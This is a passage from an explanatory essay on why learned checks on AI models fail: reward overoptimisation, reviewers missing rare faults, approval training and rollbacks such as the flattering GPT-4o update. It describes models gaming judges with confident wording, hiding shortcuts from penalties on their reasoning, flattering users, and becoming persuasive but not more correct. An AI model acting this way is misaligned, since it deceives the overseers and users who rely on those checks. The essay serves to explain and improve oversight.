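where d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the original model's, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β), and at d = α/β the whole gain has disappeared. Chen and colleagues treat this rise and fall as a general feature of learned checks.

Li and colleagues' suggested explanation is that training favours whichever signal is simplest to learn. If a judge rewards both sound arguments and confident wording, a model may learn the wording first. A penalty on what a model writes in its reasoning can fail in a similar way, because the model may learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them.

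A developer can keep a second check out of training and stop training when it begins to disagree with the check used in training. The second check also becomes less reliable if the developer repeatedly uses it to choose models. Proof checkers are much harder to fool, because a false proof passes only if it exploits a bug in the checker. Training with a proof checker can still push a model towards statements that are easy to prove but of little use.

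### What reviewers miss

People can notice problems that nobody thought to specify. Some testers, for example, felt that something was off about the flattering version of GPT-4o. But people also miss a lot. While writing proofs, Claude found bugs in open-source libraries that had gone undetected for years, even though the code was public and had automated tests.

People make mistakes in answer keys as well. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 160 exam questions that all 37 models in a comparison got wrong. In some cases where the models agreed on an answer, the test was at fault. Agreement among models can therefore be a reason to recheck the human answers. Human reviewers also share errors, though apparently less than models do. On Kohli's measure, human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models.

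The volume of answers also makes rare faults hard to find. If one answer in 2,000 contains a serious fault, a reviewer who reads 1,000 answers has a 39 percent chance of seeing at least one. If the reviewer recognises only half of the faults, the chance of finding any falls to 22 percent. Reading the answers on which models disagree is a better use of time than reading at random, but it misses the mistakes that the models share, so a reviewer also needs a random sample.

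Training a model on reviewers' approval can make its answers harder for them to judge. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that this training made a model's answers more convincing but not more often correct. People who had a few minutes to check each answer accepted more wrong ones after the training than before. Although the reviewers were outside the model, their errors were no longer independent of it, because training had rewarded answers they accepted, whether right or wrong.

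### What a rollback can undo

Restoring an earlier version of a model can correct an error that nobody understands. The developer only needs to have kept the old version and to know that it was better. OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o in about a day, long before it could have worked out which part of the update had caused the flattery.

The harm an error does depends mostly on how long it goes unnoticed. Suppose a fault affects one answer in 1,000 and a service gives ten million answers a day. If the developer takes two days to notice and one to restore the old model, users receive 30,000 faulty answers. If the developer takes two months to notice, they receive about 600,000. If the developer first releases an update to only 1 percent of users, these numbers fall a hundredfold, but there are also fewer complaints to reveal the fault.

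Rolling a model back to an earlier version does not undo its effects, such as a payment an agent has made or text that people have published and other developers have collected for training. Rollback also works poorly against slow drift, since the previous version may have nearly the same fault. For example, ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins had grown over several versions before OpenAI found the cause. To undo an error like that, a developer has to keep the old training data as well as the old models, with a record of which data came from which model.
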